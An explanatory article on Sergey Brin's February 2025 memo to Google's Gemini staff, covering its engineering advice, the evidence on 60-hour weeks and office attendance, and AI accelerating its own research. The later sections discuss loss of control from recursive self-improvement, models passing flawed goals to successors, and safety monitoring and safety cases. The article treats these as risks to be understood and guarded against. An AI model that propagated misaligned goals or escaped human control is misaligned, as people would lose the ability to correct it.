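# Sergey Brin's February 2025 memo to Google's Gemini staff

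## What the memo said and what standing it had

On 26 February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin posted an internal memo to the staff who build Gemini, Google's family of AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them. He wrote that "the final race to AGI" had begun and that Google could not go on building "nanny products". He called about 60 hours a week the "sweet spot of productivity" and recommended being in the office every weekday. The memo is about 460 words long.

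The memo's readers worked in Google DeepMind (GDM). Google created the division on 20 April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with the Brain team from its own research arm (Alba and Love, 2023). Demis Hassabis, who had been running DeepMind, became head of the merged division. He had already named AGI as its goal in his message to staff that day, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, so Brin was not setting a new goal two years later.

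AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Li (2025), in *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'*, points out that the industry has no agreed definition. In late 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a framework for classifying models by their progress toward AGI, and in 2024 Hassabis spoke of a system with "human-level cognitive capabilities". Brin's memo doesn't define the term.

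Brin had given up daily management more than five years earlier. On 3 December 2019, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that Page and Brin were leaving their posts as its chief executive and president, and that Sundar Pichai, already head of Google, would run both companies (Alphabet, 2019). The founders kept their board seats and their shares. In a farewell letter they compared themselves to proud parents, "offering advice and love, but not daily nagging". Brin planned to spend his retirement studying physics in cafés (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), but the pandemic closed them. He later told Stanford students that staying retired would have been a big mistake.

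OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, surprised Google and drew Brin fully back to the company. By the summer of 2023 he was in the office several times a week working on Gemini, Heath reported in *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI*. A hackathon attendee also gave Heath a recording in which Brin, asked why he had returned to Google, says, "I didn't want to miss out."

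Brin came back without a management job. Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025), issued two months after the memo, lists him as a director and a member of the board's Executive Committee. It also classes him as an "employee director" on a salary of $1 a year. Hassabis ran the division when Brin wrote the memo and continued to run it until August 2026, when he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over and Hassabis would become the division's chair.

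### Dates

The New York Times broke the story on Thursday 27 February 2025, in a report reprinted by the blog post *Sergey Brin Says Google Could Achieve Artificial General Intelligence If Employees Returned* (2025). The Times reporters had seen the memo and wrote that it was posted on Wednesday evening, 26 February. The Verge published the full text in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*, though secondary reports disagree on when. PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* (2025) gives Saturday 1 March, but The Verge's own wording is the better guide, and it describes the Times story as having appeared "yesterday", which points to Friday 28 February.

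Later dates can be more misleading. Fortune's article on the memo, *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025), is now dated 19 August 2025 at the top, and only a line at the foot of the page says that a version first ran on 28 February. Coverage from 2026 that mentions "the Brin memo" may mean a different one, which surfaced in April 2026 and is described in VibecodedThis's *Google Formed a Strike Team to Catch Claude Code*. In that memo Brin urged AI engineers to close a gap in coding and wrote of a "final sprint", which could be confused with the "final race" of the February 2025 memo.

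### The nine points

Brin opened by praising two years of work on Gemini. He wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that Google had all the ingredients to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. Nine short points followed, each with its own heading.

Brin expected AGI to arrive through "takeoff", a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. He thought people would have to do much of the work at first, so the ability of Google's AI to write code mattered most. The AI also had to handle "1p code", or first-party code, the software Google has written for its own use. Brin wanted the staff to become the world's most efficient coders and AI scientists by using Google's own AI.

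Under "Productivity", Brin wrote that in his experience about 60 hours a week was the most productive amount of work. He warned that people who work much longer can burn out or lose creativity. He said a small number did "the bare minimum to get by", and called them unproductive and potentially "highly demoralizing to everyone else".

In "Location", Brin argues that being together works far better for communication than "gve", probably a garbled GVC, Google's in-house abbreviation for its video conferencing. He says people working on the same problem should sit together, and reporting lines should cross as few countries, cities and buildings as possible. He then recommends coming in at least every weekday. The recommendation on reporting lines got almost no attention, though it was a bigger change than the one on weekdays for a division that had grown out of one laboratory in London and another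 in California. In "Organization", the shortest of the nine, he calls for clear responsibility and for groups that share management and technical leadership.

Brin's "simplicity" meant using a prompt wherever one works, rather than post-training a separate version of the model. Developers train a model like Gemini in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from a large body of text and other data. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions or do a particular job. A team that wants a model to summarize email, for example, can post-train its own version or give the common model written instructions, called a prompt.

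His example of needless complexity was LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a way to customize a model without retraining all of it. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. Engineers leave one of these grids, W, unchanged and train two thin grids, B and A, whose product they add to it, giving W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of width 8 together hold 65,536. But each add-on is another part to maintain, and to retrain when the main model changes, which is presumably what bothered Brin. His ideal was "one recipe and one model" that staff could prompt for different uses.

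Under "Excellence", Brin asks for things to work, including evals (the standard tests developers use to measure a model) and even dashboards and the messages in internal tools. Under "Speed", he asks for fast products, models and tools, and says nobody should have to wait 20 minutes to run a bit of Python on Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers.

The memo's longest point is about experiments. Brin wanted teams to run quick, small tests of many ideas and try the promising ones on larger models. An idea whose advantage grows with the size of the model is good evidence that the advantage is real. He thought teams that work only at large scale drift into minor tweaks and "overfitting to evals", which means tuning a model until its test scores rise without improving its general ability. He also mentioned "checkpoint sniping" without explaining it. The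 phrase presumably refers to saving many checkpoints, which are copies of a model from partway through training, and picking the one that scores best. Because scores vary randomly between copies, the top score usually overstates how good that copy is.

The last item, "No punting", is under thirty words long. Brin wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". Filters are checks that block a request or an answer, and punts are stock replies that dodge the question. He said the company needed capable products and needed to trust its users.

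After its opening, the memo is mostly engineering advice. Well over half of the roughly 400 words in that part cover code, simplicity, excellence, speed and small experiments, while a little under a third cover working hours and location. Brin wrote about as many words on small experiments as on working hours.

### What the press picked out

The Times mentioned the office in its headline. Its report discussed the memo alongside return-to-office orders at Amazon, AT&T, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and interpreted it as a sign that Brin thought AGI could be within reach. The report mentioned that he wanted staff to use more of Google's AI for coding, but it focused on people working harder together in the office.

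The Verge based its headline on the memo's last point, which "stuck out the most" to its writer. The writer noted that Brin had attended President Trump's inauguration and concluded that he was "seemingly" pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails, the measures that limit what an AI product will do. "Guardrails" is The Verge's word for what Brin called filters and punts, and he did not specify which ones he wanted removed. The Verge also printed the whole memo, without which the engineering points would be hard to assess.

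Other outlets worked from the Times story and made the memo sound more binding. Crouse (2025), in *Google Wants Employees to Work '60 Hours a Week' to Develop AGI*, presented Brin's view as Google's. Xataka On's *Sergey Brin calls for 12 hour workdays five days a week* went further, claiming that employees "must work at least 60 hours a week and abandon remote work". Brin set no such minimum, and he warned against working far more than 60 hours. Slashdot's *Google's Sergey Brin Urges Workers To the Office at Least Every Weekday* (2025) called the memo a "directive" but correctly reported that official policy had not changed.

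Later reports also widened the memo's audience. Brin wrote to hundreds of people in one division, and The Verge said explicitly that he did not mean the memo for all of Google. In December 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that he had recommended that "Google employees" come to the offices in Mountain View, California, where the company is based, and Fortune (2026) repeated this two months later. The memo does not name any city.

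### Advice from a founder

In February 2025, Google's rule was three days a week in the office. CoStar News' *Google co-founder says employees should be in office 'at least' every weekday* (2025) described this as a mandate, and the Times stated that the memo did not alter it. A Google spokeswoman declined to comment. Brin attached no penalty to the five days a week he called for, but Google enforced its three-day rule on at least some people. Fortune reported that, early in 2025, the company told some remote workers to start coming to their nearest office three days a week or take a voluntary buyout.

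Brin phrases some points as observation or advice and others more forcefully. The line about 60 hours is an observation from experience, and the line about weekdays begins "I recommend". Other sentences read like orders, such as the ban on "unnecessary technical complexities" and the statement that Google "can't keep building nanny products". But Brin held no post that authorized him to give Gemini staff orders. Pichai was the executive "responsible and accountable for leading Google" under the arrangement Brin and Page had announced in 2019, and Hassabis headed the division.

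Brin also had standing as a major shareholder. He and Page together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet because their class of stock carries ten votes a share, while the ordinary class carries one. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an undated shareholder proposal, puts their joint total at 52%. Shareholders elect the board, so the two founders can decide who sits on it if they act together. Brin cannot do so alone, and a vote on directors is a remote threat to an engineer deciding whether to come into the office.

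Brin's presence at Google probably mattered more. By 2023 he was holding weekly discussions of new research with employees and reportedly had a hand in some hiring decisions, and the Times noted that he sometimes filed code requests. The memo's complaint that some employees were demoralizing everyone else therefore came from someone who might work alongside its readers and have a say in who joined their teams.

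The memo was also in line with the direction Pichai, the chief executive, had already chosen. Late in 2024 he told employees that the stakes for 2025 were high and that they needed "to move faster as a company". PYMNTS reported those remarks alongside Brin's. Hassabis seems not to have minded Brin giving direction in his division, and Fortune quotes him as calling Brin's hands-on return "fantastic".

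The most direct account of Brin's influence is a Reuters report from a year and a half later, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). Cai reports that Brin still had no executive title but used the "implicit power" of a co-founder to steer resources toward the work he favored, including AI that improves itself. This rests on one anonymous source and describes the months before August 2026, so it is only indirect evidence about February 2025. Cai also reports, from two sources, that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after getting the model started in 2023. If so, Hassabis was already somewhat removed from the Gemini staff's daily work when they received the memo, while Brin was often in the building.

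## Sixty hours a week and the office every weekday

Brin cited only his own experience for the 60-hour figure, and he did not define the "sweet spot of productivity." It could mean the most output per hour, the most output per week, or the most weekly output someone can keep up for months or years. These can differ, since a person who works more slowly when tired may still get more done in 60 hours than in 40.

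A 60-hour week produces more than a 40-hour week if average output per hour falls by less than a third. To be a sweet spot, 60 hours must also beat nearby options such as 50, which it does only if average output per hour is less than a sixth lower. Sixty hours is 12 hours a day over five days or 10 over six, and the memo's recommendation to be in the office "at least" every weekday leaves room for a Saturday.

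Brin's experience of watching many engineers work can't settle the question, because the most motivated engineers may choose the longest hours. If so, they will probably get more done than their colleagues for reasons that have little to do with hours.

### Hours and output

The most useful figures come from British munitions factories in the First World War. Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014) reanalyzes records that government investigators collected there, mostly in 1916. His main data are 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers (about 140 women, 56 men and 15 youths) whose weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. He could compare each group's long weeks with its short ones, which largely avoids the problem with Brin's experience.

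Output rose in proportion to weekly hours up to 49, then more and more slowly until it peaked at about 63 hours, after which it fell. The table uses Pencavel's fitted curve to estimate output for workweeks of different lengths, with output at 40 hours set to 100.

| Hours per week | Output per week | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 49 | 123 | 100 |
| 55 | 134 | 98 |
| 60 | 139 | 93 |
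| 63 | 140 | 89 |
| 70 | 135 | 77 |

In these data, Brin's 60-hour week produced nearly 40% more than a 40-hour week and came close to the maximum weekly output. Output per hour, however, had passed its peak, and the sixtieth hour added only about a fifth as much as an hour in a week below 49. The curve is uncertain for long weeks. The version in the table implies that going from 49 to 60 hours added 14% to output, but a simpler equation that Pencavel fitted to the weeks of 49 hours or more implies an increase of under 4%.

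At the same total hours, working on Sunday cut the week's output by about 10%. Once Pencavel allowed for this, the point at which weekly output peaked moved up to 68 hours. That favors a 60-hour week with a free weekend over one spread across all seven days. But a free weekend means 12-hour days, and Pencavel also had hourly records from 12-hour shifts, in which women worked for ten and a half hours. Their hourly output rose for the first four to six hours and then declined, ending nearly a quarter below its peak in one of his statistical fits.

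Some records show no threshold. Among 43 women doing some of the heaviest work in shell-making, output rose with hours in roughly a straight line up to 63 hours a week. *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, a review by the scheduling company Soon, describes a 2017 study by Collewet and Sauermann of 332 agents at a Dutch call center. Agents who worked 1% longer in a day handled about 0.9% more calls, and the researchers found no point at which this changed. However, the agents averaged under five hours a day and none worked much more than 43 hours in a week, so the study provides no evidence about 60-hour weeks.

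None of this covers output over months. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) returned to the munitions records to relate each week's output to the hours worked in the weeks around it. He hypothesized that a long week leaves workers too little time to recover, so their later work suffers. If so, people should regularly work fewer hours than the number that maximizes a single week's output. The records also leave out workers who were too ill to come in, which would hide some of the harm. In January 1916, the committee behind the investigations recommended at most 60 hours a week for women and 65 to 67 for men. By its final report in April 1918, it thought those limits were too high and that factories could cut hours further without losing output.

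In AI research too, extra hours probably add less eventually, but the exact numbers probably don't carry over. Pencavel expected the threshold to vary across workers and types of work. One shell is worth about as much as another, whereas a researcher's week might produce one very good idea, or a bug that wastes a large training run. Tiredness could therefore do more harm in research than in a factory, which fits with Brin's warning about lost creativity. On the other hand, research is less physically tiring than lifting shells, and researchers may spend some of a long day waiting for experiments to finish.

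Employers also have reasons to want longer hours than their employees do. Pencavel notes that some costs, such as recruitment, depend on the number of workers rather than the hours they work, which encourages firms to have fewer people work longer. If staff are on a fixed salary, the firm also gets the sixtieth hour for no extra pay, even if that hour is only a fifth as productive, while the employee gives up a full hour.

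### Health above 55 hours

Brin's 60 hours falls in the range where the evidence of harm to health is strongest. *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* (Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues, 2021), which gives joint estimates for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, draws on reviews comparing people who worked 55 hours or more a week with people who worked 35 to 40. The long-hours group had a 35% higher risk of stroke, across seven studies with about 163,000 participants. Its risk of dying from ischemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, was 17% higher, across 22 studies with about 340,000 participants.

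The evidence is weaker for shorter hours. At 49 to 54 hours a week, the estimated increase in stroke risk was 13%, but the reviewers rated the evidence as limited, and they found no clear increase in heart disease. At 41 to 48 hours, they judged the evidence inadequate for both diseases.

Pega and colleagues attributed 745,194 deaths in 2016 to working 55 hours or more a week. They estimated the number with a model that applies the increases in risk to the populations working those hours. The underlying studies are observational, and the reviewers rated their quality as moderate.

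Most of the deaths were at ages 60 to 79, among people who had worked such hours between the ages of 45 and 74, according to UCLA COEH (2021), an occupational health center at the University of California, Los Angeles. A young engineer's risk of stroke is small and would still be small after a 35% increase, and a few months of long weeks are different from a career of them. So it matters how long Brin's "final race" lasts, and the memo gives no end date.

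### Sitting together and coming in

Brin advised people working on the same thing to sit together, and everyone to come in at least every weekday. The evidence for sitting together is much better than for daily attendance.

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer between 2019 and 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat in one building and others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. This difference stopped mattering when the offices closed in 2020, so the researchers could see what the teams in one building lost by no longer sitting together.

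While the offices were open, engineers in single-building teams received 23.9% more comments on their code than engineers in split teams. Most of that advantage disappeared when everyone began working from home. The researchers estimated that sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3%, based on a comparison of the two groups before and after the change that accounted for differences between individual engineers. Useful comments made up a disproportionate share of those lost, according to the researchers' machine-learning ratings.

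Code quality improved too after the retailer called staff back three days a week in 2023. Engineers whose teammates shared their office were 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than engineers with distant teammates, a large difference when only 3.5% of code changes had one. Younger and newer staff benefited most, while experienced engineers did most of the reviewing and wrote less code themselves. Overall, engineers in teams that shared an office made about 12% fewer code changes a month.

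Before the pandemic, these engineers were 29 years old on average and had been at the company for only 1.4 years. A team of senior AI researchers would learn less from sitting together and lose more output.

Brin's remark about minimizing reporting lines "across countries, cities, and buildings" seems better supported after this study than it might have in 2025. Emanuel and colleagues found that working a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback about as much as working several states apart. Even one distant teammate seemed to reduce feedback among people who still sat together, partly because teams moved the whole meeting online if anyone had to join remotely. By the same logic, though, a Gemini engineer in California whose closest collaborators are in London gains little from coming into the office on a Friday.

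*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports the nearest test of Brin's weekday recommendation, a randomized trial with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, from August 2021 to January 2022. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all five days. The trial therefore compared three office days with five, the same difference as between Google's policy and Brin's recommendation.

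Over the six months, 4.8% of the hybrid group quit, compared with 7.2% of the group in the office full time. Bloom and colleagues found no difference in performance reviews, including innovation scores, or in promotions over the following two years. They also found no difference in lines of code among 653 computer engineers. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6% on average; afterward, they thought it raised productivity by 1%.

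The trial is fairly strong evidence that two extra days in the office make little difference, but it doesn't show much about what happens when a whole team comes in five days a week, which is what Brin wanted. Birthdays decided who could stay home, so on Wednesdays and Fridays many full-time office workers would have had absent teammates. A travel company's staff may also depend less on chance conversations than people inventing new training methods do.

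### Reactions

Some Google employees told The Verge it was ironic for Brin to recommend 12-hour days after he and Page had arguably left the company "rudderless" by retiring in 2019, just before the AI boom. That is a fair complaint about Brin as the source of the advice, but it has no bearing on whether 60 hours is the right number. Brin had also been back for around two years by then. His own office hours were unknown, as Google hadn't responded to a request for comment when Wilkins wrote *Google Cofounder Exhorts Employees to Work 60-Hour Weeks to Create AI*, an openly hostile article for the technology site Futurism.

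Wilkins also objected that Google was asking engineers to work harder on technology meant to replace them. Gizmodo's *Google’s Sergey Brin Says Engineers Should Work 60-Hour Weeks in Office* likened Brin to a manager who asks a senior employee to train a cheaper successor. The memo gives this objection some support, since it says AI will "probably initially" need a lot of human help to improve itself, which implies it will need less later. But Gizmodo also reported the counterargument that cheaper coding could create more work for engineers by letting companies build products they previously had no time for. It added that executives who talk about replacing engineers have an interest in saving money and exciting investors. The objection is strongest if Brin is right about takeoff, because the engineers' extra hours would then hasten their replacement.

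In *A 60-hour week to ramp up AI development?*, an article for the trade site ITPro, Kelly argued that developers were already overworked. He cited a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, in which nearly three-quarters of developers had experienced burnout at some point in their careers, though the figure doesn't show that long hours were the cause. He also cited Gallup's estimate that American employees worked an average of 42.9 hours a week in 2024, about 17 fewer than Brin's 60. Kelly suggested hiring more developers instead. That would spread the hours, but a bigger team needs more coordination, which Brin was trying to reduce.

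People outside Google argued about the memo on LinkedIn, and CTV News collected some of their posts. Catherine Eadie, a workplace mental health educator, called the 60-hour week "burnout waiting to happen". A chief operating officer at an analytics business replied, in effect, that Brin was only being honest, because successful people have always worked long hours. Even if that's true, it doesn't account for people who worked long hours and didn't succeed.

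Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had made a similar case the year before. In a talk at Stanford, he blamed remote work for Google's lag in generative AI and praised startups where people "work like hell", according to Kelly. Schmidt later backtracked. The chief executive of the AI chipmaker Cerebras went further than Brin or Schmidt, saying that entrepreneurs should work "every waking minute". In *It’s not 40 hours*, Burleigh (2025) contrasted this view with that of workplace experts who thought such hours outrageous. But entrepreneurs usually own much of what they are building, and most of Brin's readers owned far less of Google than he did.

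### Attendance and long hours after the memo

Two days after the memo, CoStar News (2025) wrote that the AI race could mean "big changes" to Google's office policy. By April 2025, Google was enforcing its three-day rule on more remote workers but had not adopted Brin's five days. Nolan (2025) reported in *Google is demanding some remote workers move within 50 miles* that remote staff in Google Technical Services had to start coming in three days a week or take a voluntary exit package. Google offered them a one-time payment to move within 50 miles of an office. Remote staff in human resources had to come in on the same schedule or lose their roles. A Google spokesperson said some teams had asked remote employees living near an office to return, and that working together in person was important for innovation.

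Nolan mentions Brin's memo as background but does not say that it caused any of this. It is an unlikely cause, because Google's buyout offers to remote workers had begun before the memo and neither unit in the April report builds Gemini. Amazon and X already required five days a week in the office.

Long hours were spreading at AI startups as well. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, an August newsletter for software engineers, compared their schedules to "996", the 72-hour week once common at Chinese technology companies (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). Brin's 60 hours over five days also comes to 12 hours a day. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, expected more than 80 hours a week. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, defended this by saying that the company was upfront about it when hiring. He acknowledged that this didn't apply to people who had joined Windsurf, another coding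 company, and ended up at Cognition.

Orosz lists Brin's memo as one example of the trend, alongside startups such as Lovable and Replit, and does not treat it as the cause. He attributes the long hours to a belief that the first company to reach AGI will dominate, and to the money early employees can make. He argues that someone might work 80-hour weeks for one to three years if it earned them $10 million, but not indefinitely for less than a 40-hour job pays. He expected such schedules to lead to more sick leave and resignations, and to put off good candidates with families or long commutes. He also noted that Cognition's Devin was among the least-mentioned AI tools in his 2025 survey of engineers, despite the company's long hours, although one company's results aren't enough to isolate the effect of its schedule. A retired engineer wrote to him that her generation had worked similar hours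 in the 1970s, eating burgers at 7 a.m. after a night spent on system crashes.

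## The final race to AGI and self-improving AI

Brin's argument for hurrying takes up only a few sentences of the memo. He moved from takeoff to the importance of code, and then to the need to outpace rivals. He offered no evidence for these steps, which is unsurprising in a note to people who build AI.

### AGI through takeoff

Brin's priorities depend on his view that AI will start improving itself before AGI arrives. If so, a company should concentrate on giving its models the skills of an AI researcher and let them help with everything else later. If people will instead reach AGI by ordinary research, with self-improvement only afterward, the company should work on whatever its models still do badly, which may or may not be coding.

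By June 2026 Brin seems to have made this order part of his definition of AGI. CEOInterviews.AI's *Sergey Brin* (2026), a transcript and summary of a question session at an event for AI developers, reports that he defined AGI as AI that can improve itself and acknowledged that other people use a broader definition, which includes acting in the physical world. His definition makes "AGI will happen with takeoff" nearly true by definition, so the claim is no longer a prediction that a self-improving AI would go on to match people at most other things.

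Takeoff also requires more than AI that helps with research. Suppose a company needs 12 months to double its models' ability. If each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, the doublings take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and infinitely many would fit into five years. In practice, something else would run out first. But if each doubling takes a fifth longer than the one before, progress slows even though AI is helping throughout.

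Progress could slow like this because researchers use up the easy ideas first. They also need computing power to test ideas, and faster coding doesn't produce more chips. Brin's advice to run many small experiments before scaling up would help researchers test more ideas on the same chips, but not ideas that only work in large models.

### Writing code and doing research

AI has become far better at coding since the memo. In March 2025, the best public models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, they could do tasks of up to 27 hours from a newer, harder set, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

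Brin's demand that the AI work on Google's own code was sensible, because models learn mostly from public code and Google's internal systems are private. A model that does well on public tests can still do poorly on Google's internal code. By 2026, AI was generating about half of new code at Google, by Alphabet's count, though that figure doesn't measure how much faster the work got done.

Writing code is only part of research. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how faster coding affects researchers' productivity. He took an eightfold rise in code output, based on figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. He used Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula, which in this case multiplies the square root of a researcher's coding output by the square root of their other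 work. Under this formula, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

Kwa's estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It would fall further if AI writes longer code for the same job, and rise if AI also helps with work other than coding. If coding can't substitute for other work at all, even instant coding would only double a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

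The best evidence on research as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

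METR based the public part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

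Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment for much of the conclusion, which doesn't cover messy tasks without clear answers.

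Even so, the assessment supports Brin's view that AI would first improve itself "with a lot of human help". METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The evidence for prioritizing code is less direct. Anthropic was ahead of Google in coding and its research was speeding up, which fits Brin's argument, but METR published no breakdown of which parts of the work AI had accelerated most.

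Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from METR's estimate to how much faster researchers must be getting things done. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes roughly as follows:

- AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each supplied half of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
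- Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times.
- Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so the speedup has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That brings Cotra to about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. Self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

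If a team followed Brin's advice on hours and went from 50 to 60 a week, it would do at most 20% more work. By the same formula, that would speed up its algorithmic progress by about 10%. If Cotra is even roughly right, better AI tools matter far more than longer weeks, and Brin was right to put code at the top of his list, above hours.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. About a year of data from one company is weak support for that extrapolation, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

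### What winning would mean

Brin didn't explain what he meant by "final" or by winning. Companies can't agree on who reached AGI first if they disagree about what it is. His later definition doesn't settle this, because AI can improve itself to varying degrees. METR's assessment describes AI that already does much to speed up the development of its successors but still needs people for the most important parts.

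"Final" also suggests that whoever comes first will stay first. That could happen if takeoff turns a small lead into a large one. If one company doubles its rate of progress and its rival doesn't, the gap between them grows each year by a year's progress at the old rate. But the lead stays small if rivals also speed up or copy the leader's methods.

Leads have been short so far. Cai reports that Google's Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, before new models from Anthropic and OpenAI put Google behind again. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that in early December OpenAI declared a "code red", its highest alert level, to improve ChatGPT. A lasting lead could still emerge later, since takeoff in Brin's sense had not happened yet.

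By August 2026 other companies were also pursuing self-improving AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement. A startup called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to work on it. Another startup, Discovery Loop, had money and computing power from Google and planned to use its automated research system on its own AI first. These efforts don't show that Brin was right about takeoff, but companies that expect the winner to keep its lead have a reason to race even if that expectation is wrong.

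### The case for care

If AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI, that is also a reason to be careful. A model with a flaw in its goals could pass the flaw on to the models it helps build, and people would have less time to notice. Anyone who stole such a model could use it to do much of their own AI research. Yet Brin wrote nothing in the memo about alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), security or losing control of AI. He mentioned restrictions on Gemini only to complain that there were too many.

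One reply is that a short note on productivity isn't a safety policy, and that Google had other people working on safety. On 2 April 2025, five weeks after the memo, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a long paper that concentrates on misuse by people and on misaligned AI. It proposes countering misuse by finding dangerous capabilities early, then protecting models with security, access limits and monitoring. It also outlines how to combine such measures into a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

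A paper with 30 authors takes more than five weeks to write, so the division was almost certainly working on it when Brin posted his memo. His silence on safety is therefore poor evidence that Google was neglecting AGI safety, but better evidence of what he wanted the Gemini staff to think about. His list of what mattered for winning included dashboards and slow Python jobs, and he could easily have added a sentence on safety. The paper doesn't show how the company would choose if a safety test threatened to delay a model.

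Brin had written about AI differently seven years earlier. In Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter*, which he signed as the company's president, he asked how AI systems might manipulate people, how anyone could understand their inner workings, and whether they were safe. His list of uses for AI included creating better neural networks, a limited case of AI helping to build AI. He wanted Alphabet to lead in the ethics of AI as well as the technology, and called for "deep responsibility, care, and humility". *Google founder warns of AI's 'sci-fi style sentience' potential* (Cuthbertson, 2018) covered the letter that April as a warning. Such language is more expected in a public letter to shareholders than in an internal note, so the contrast doesn't prove that Brin had changed his mind. But the letter's questions had become more pressing by 2025, at least if he was right that takeoff was coming.

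Safety commentators seem to have written very little about the memo. Futurism quoted Timnit Gebru, a former member of Google's ethical AI team, asking "What kind of pissing contest is this?" about the drive to build the biggest model, but she said this on a podcast in 2023, before the memo. The DeepMind paper got more of a response. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) contrasted the paper's call for long-term planning with the determination of many industry leaders and officials to beat China to AGI. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, another company in the race, also responded to the paper. In *Import AI 407* (2025), he praised Google DeepMind for being honest about misalignment and was puzzled that such worrying statements from AI companies drew so little attention.

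Much of the later criticism of racing applies to Brin's argument without mentioning him. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts something close to Brin's premises but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away and would probably go very badly, possibly killing everyone, and he points out that the companies could choose to stop. The disagreement is about whether anyone could control the result, a question Brin's memo leaves out, although winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built.

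METR's work at Anthropic also shows how a company could miss a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR could check this only because Anthropic gave its evaluators access.

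### Google after the memo

Gemini 3 briefly took the lead nine months after the memo. The memo may have helped, but Google had made other changes by then. In 2025 Pichai named Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's technology chief, as Google's chief AI architect. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had taken over the development of Gemini models by the middle of that year. Brin later called it "a little bit exaggerated" to credit his presence for Gemini's momentum.

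By April 2026 Google was behind in coding, the skill Brin had put first. That month he told hundreds of employees at a town hall that the division had to move faster, and The Information was the first to report the "final sprint" memo. According to TechRadar, Google formed a "strike team" to build AI agents for coding and research, and it might never release the results to the public. This fits the 2025 memo's emphasis on using Google's AI on the company's code.

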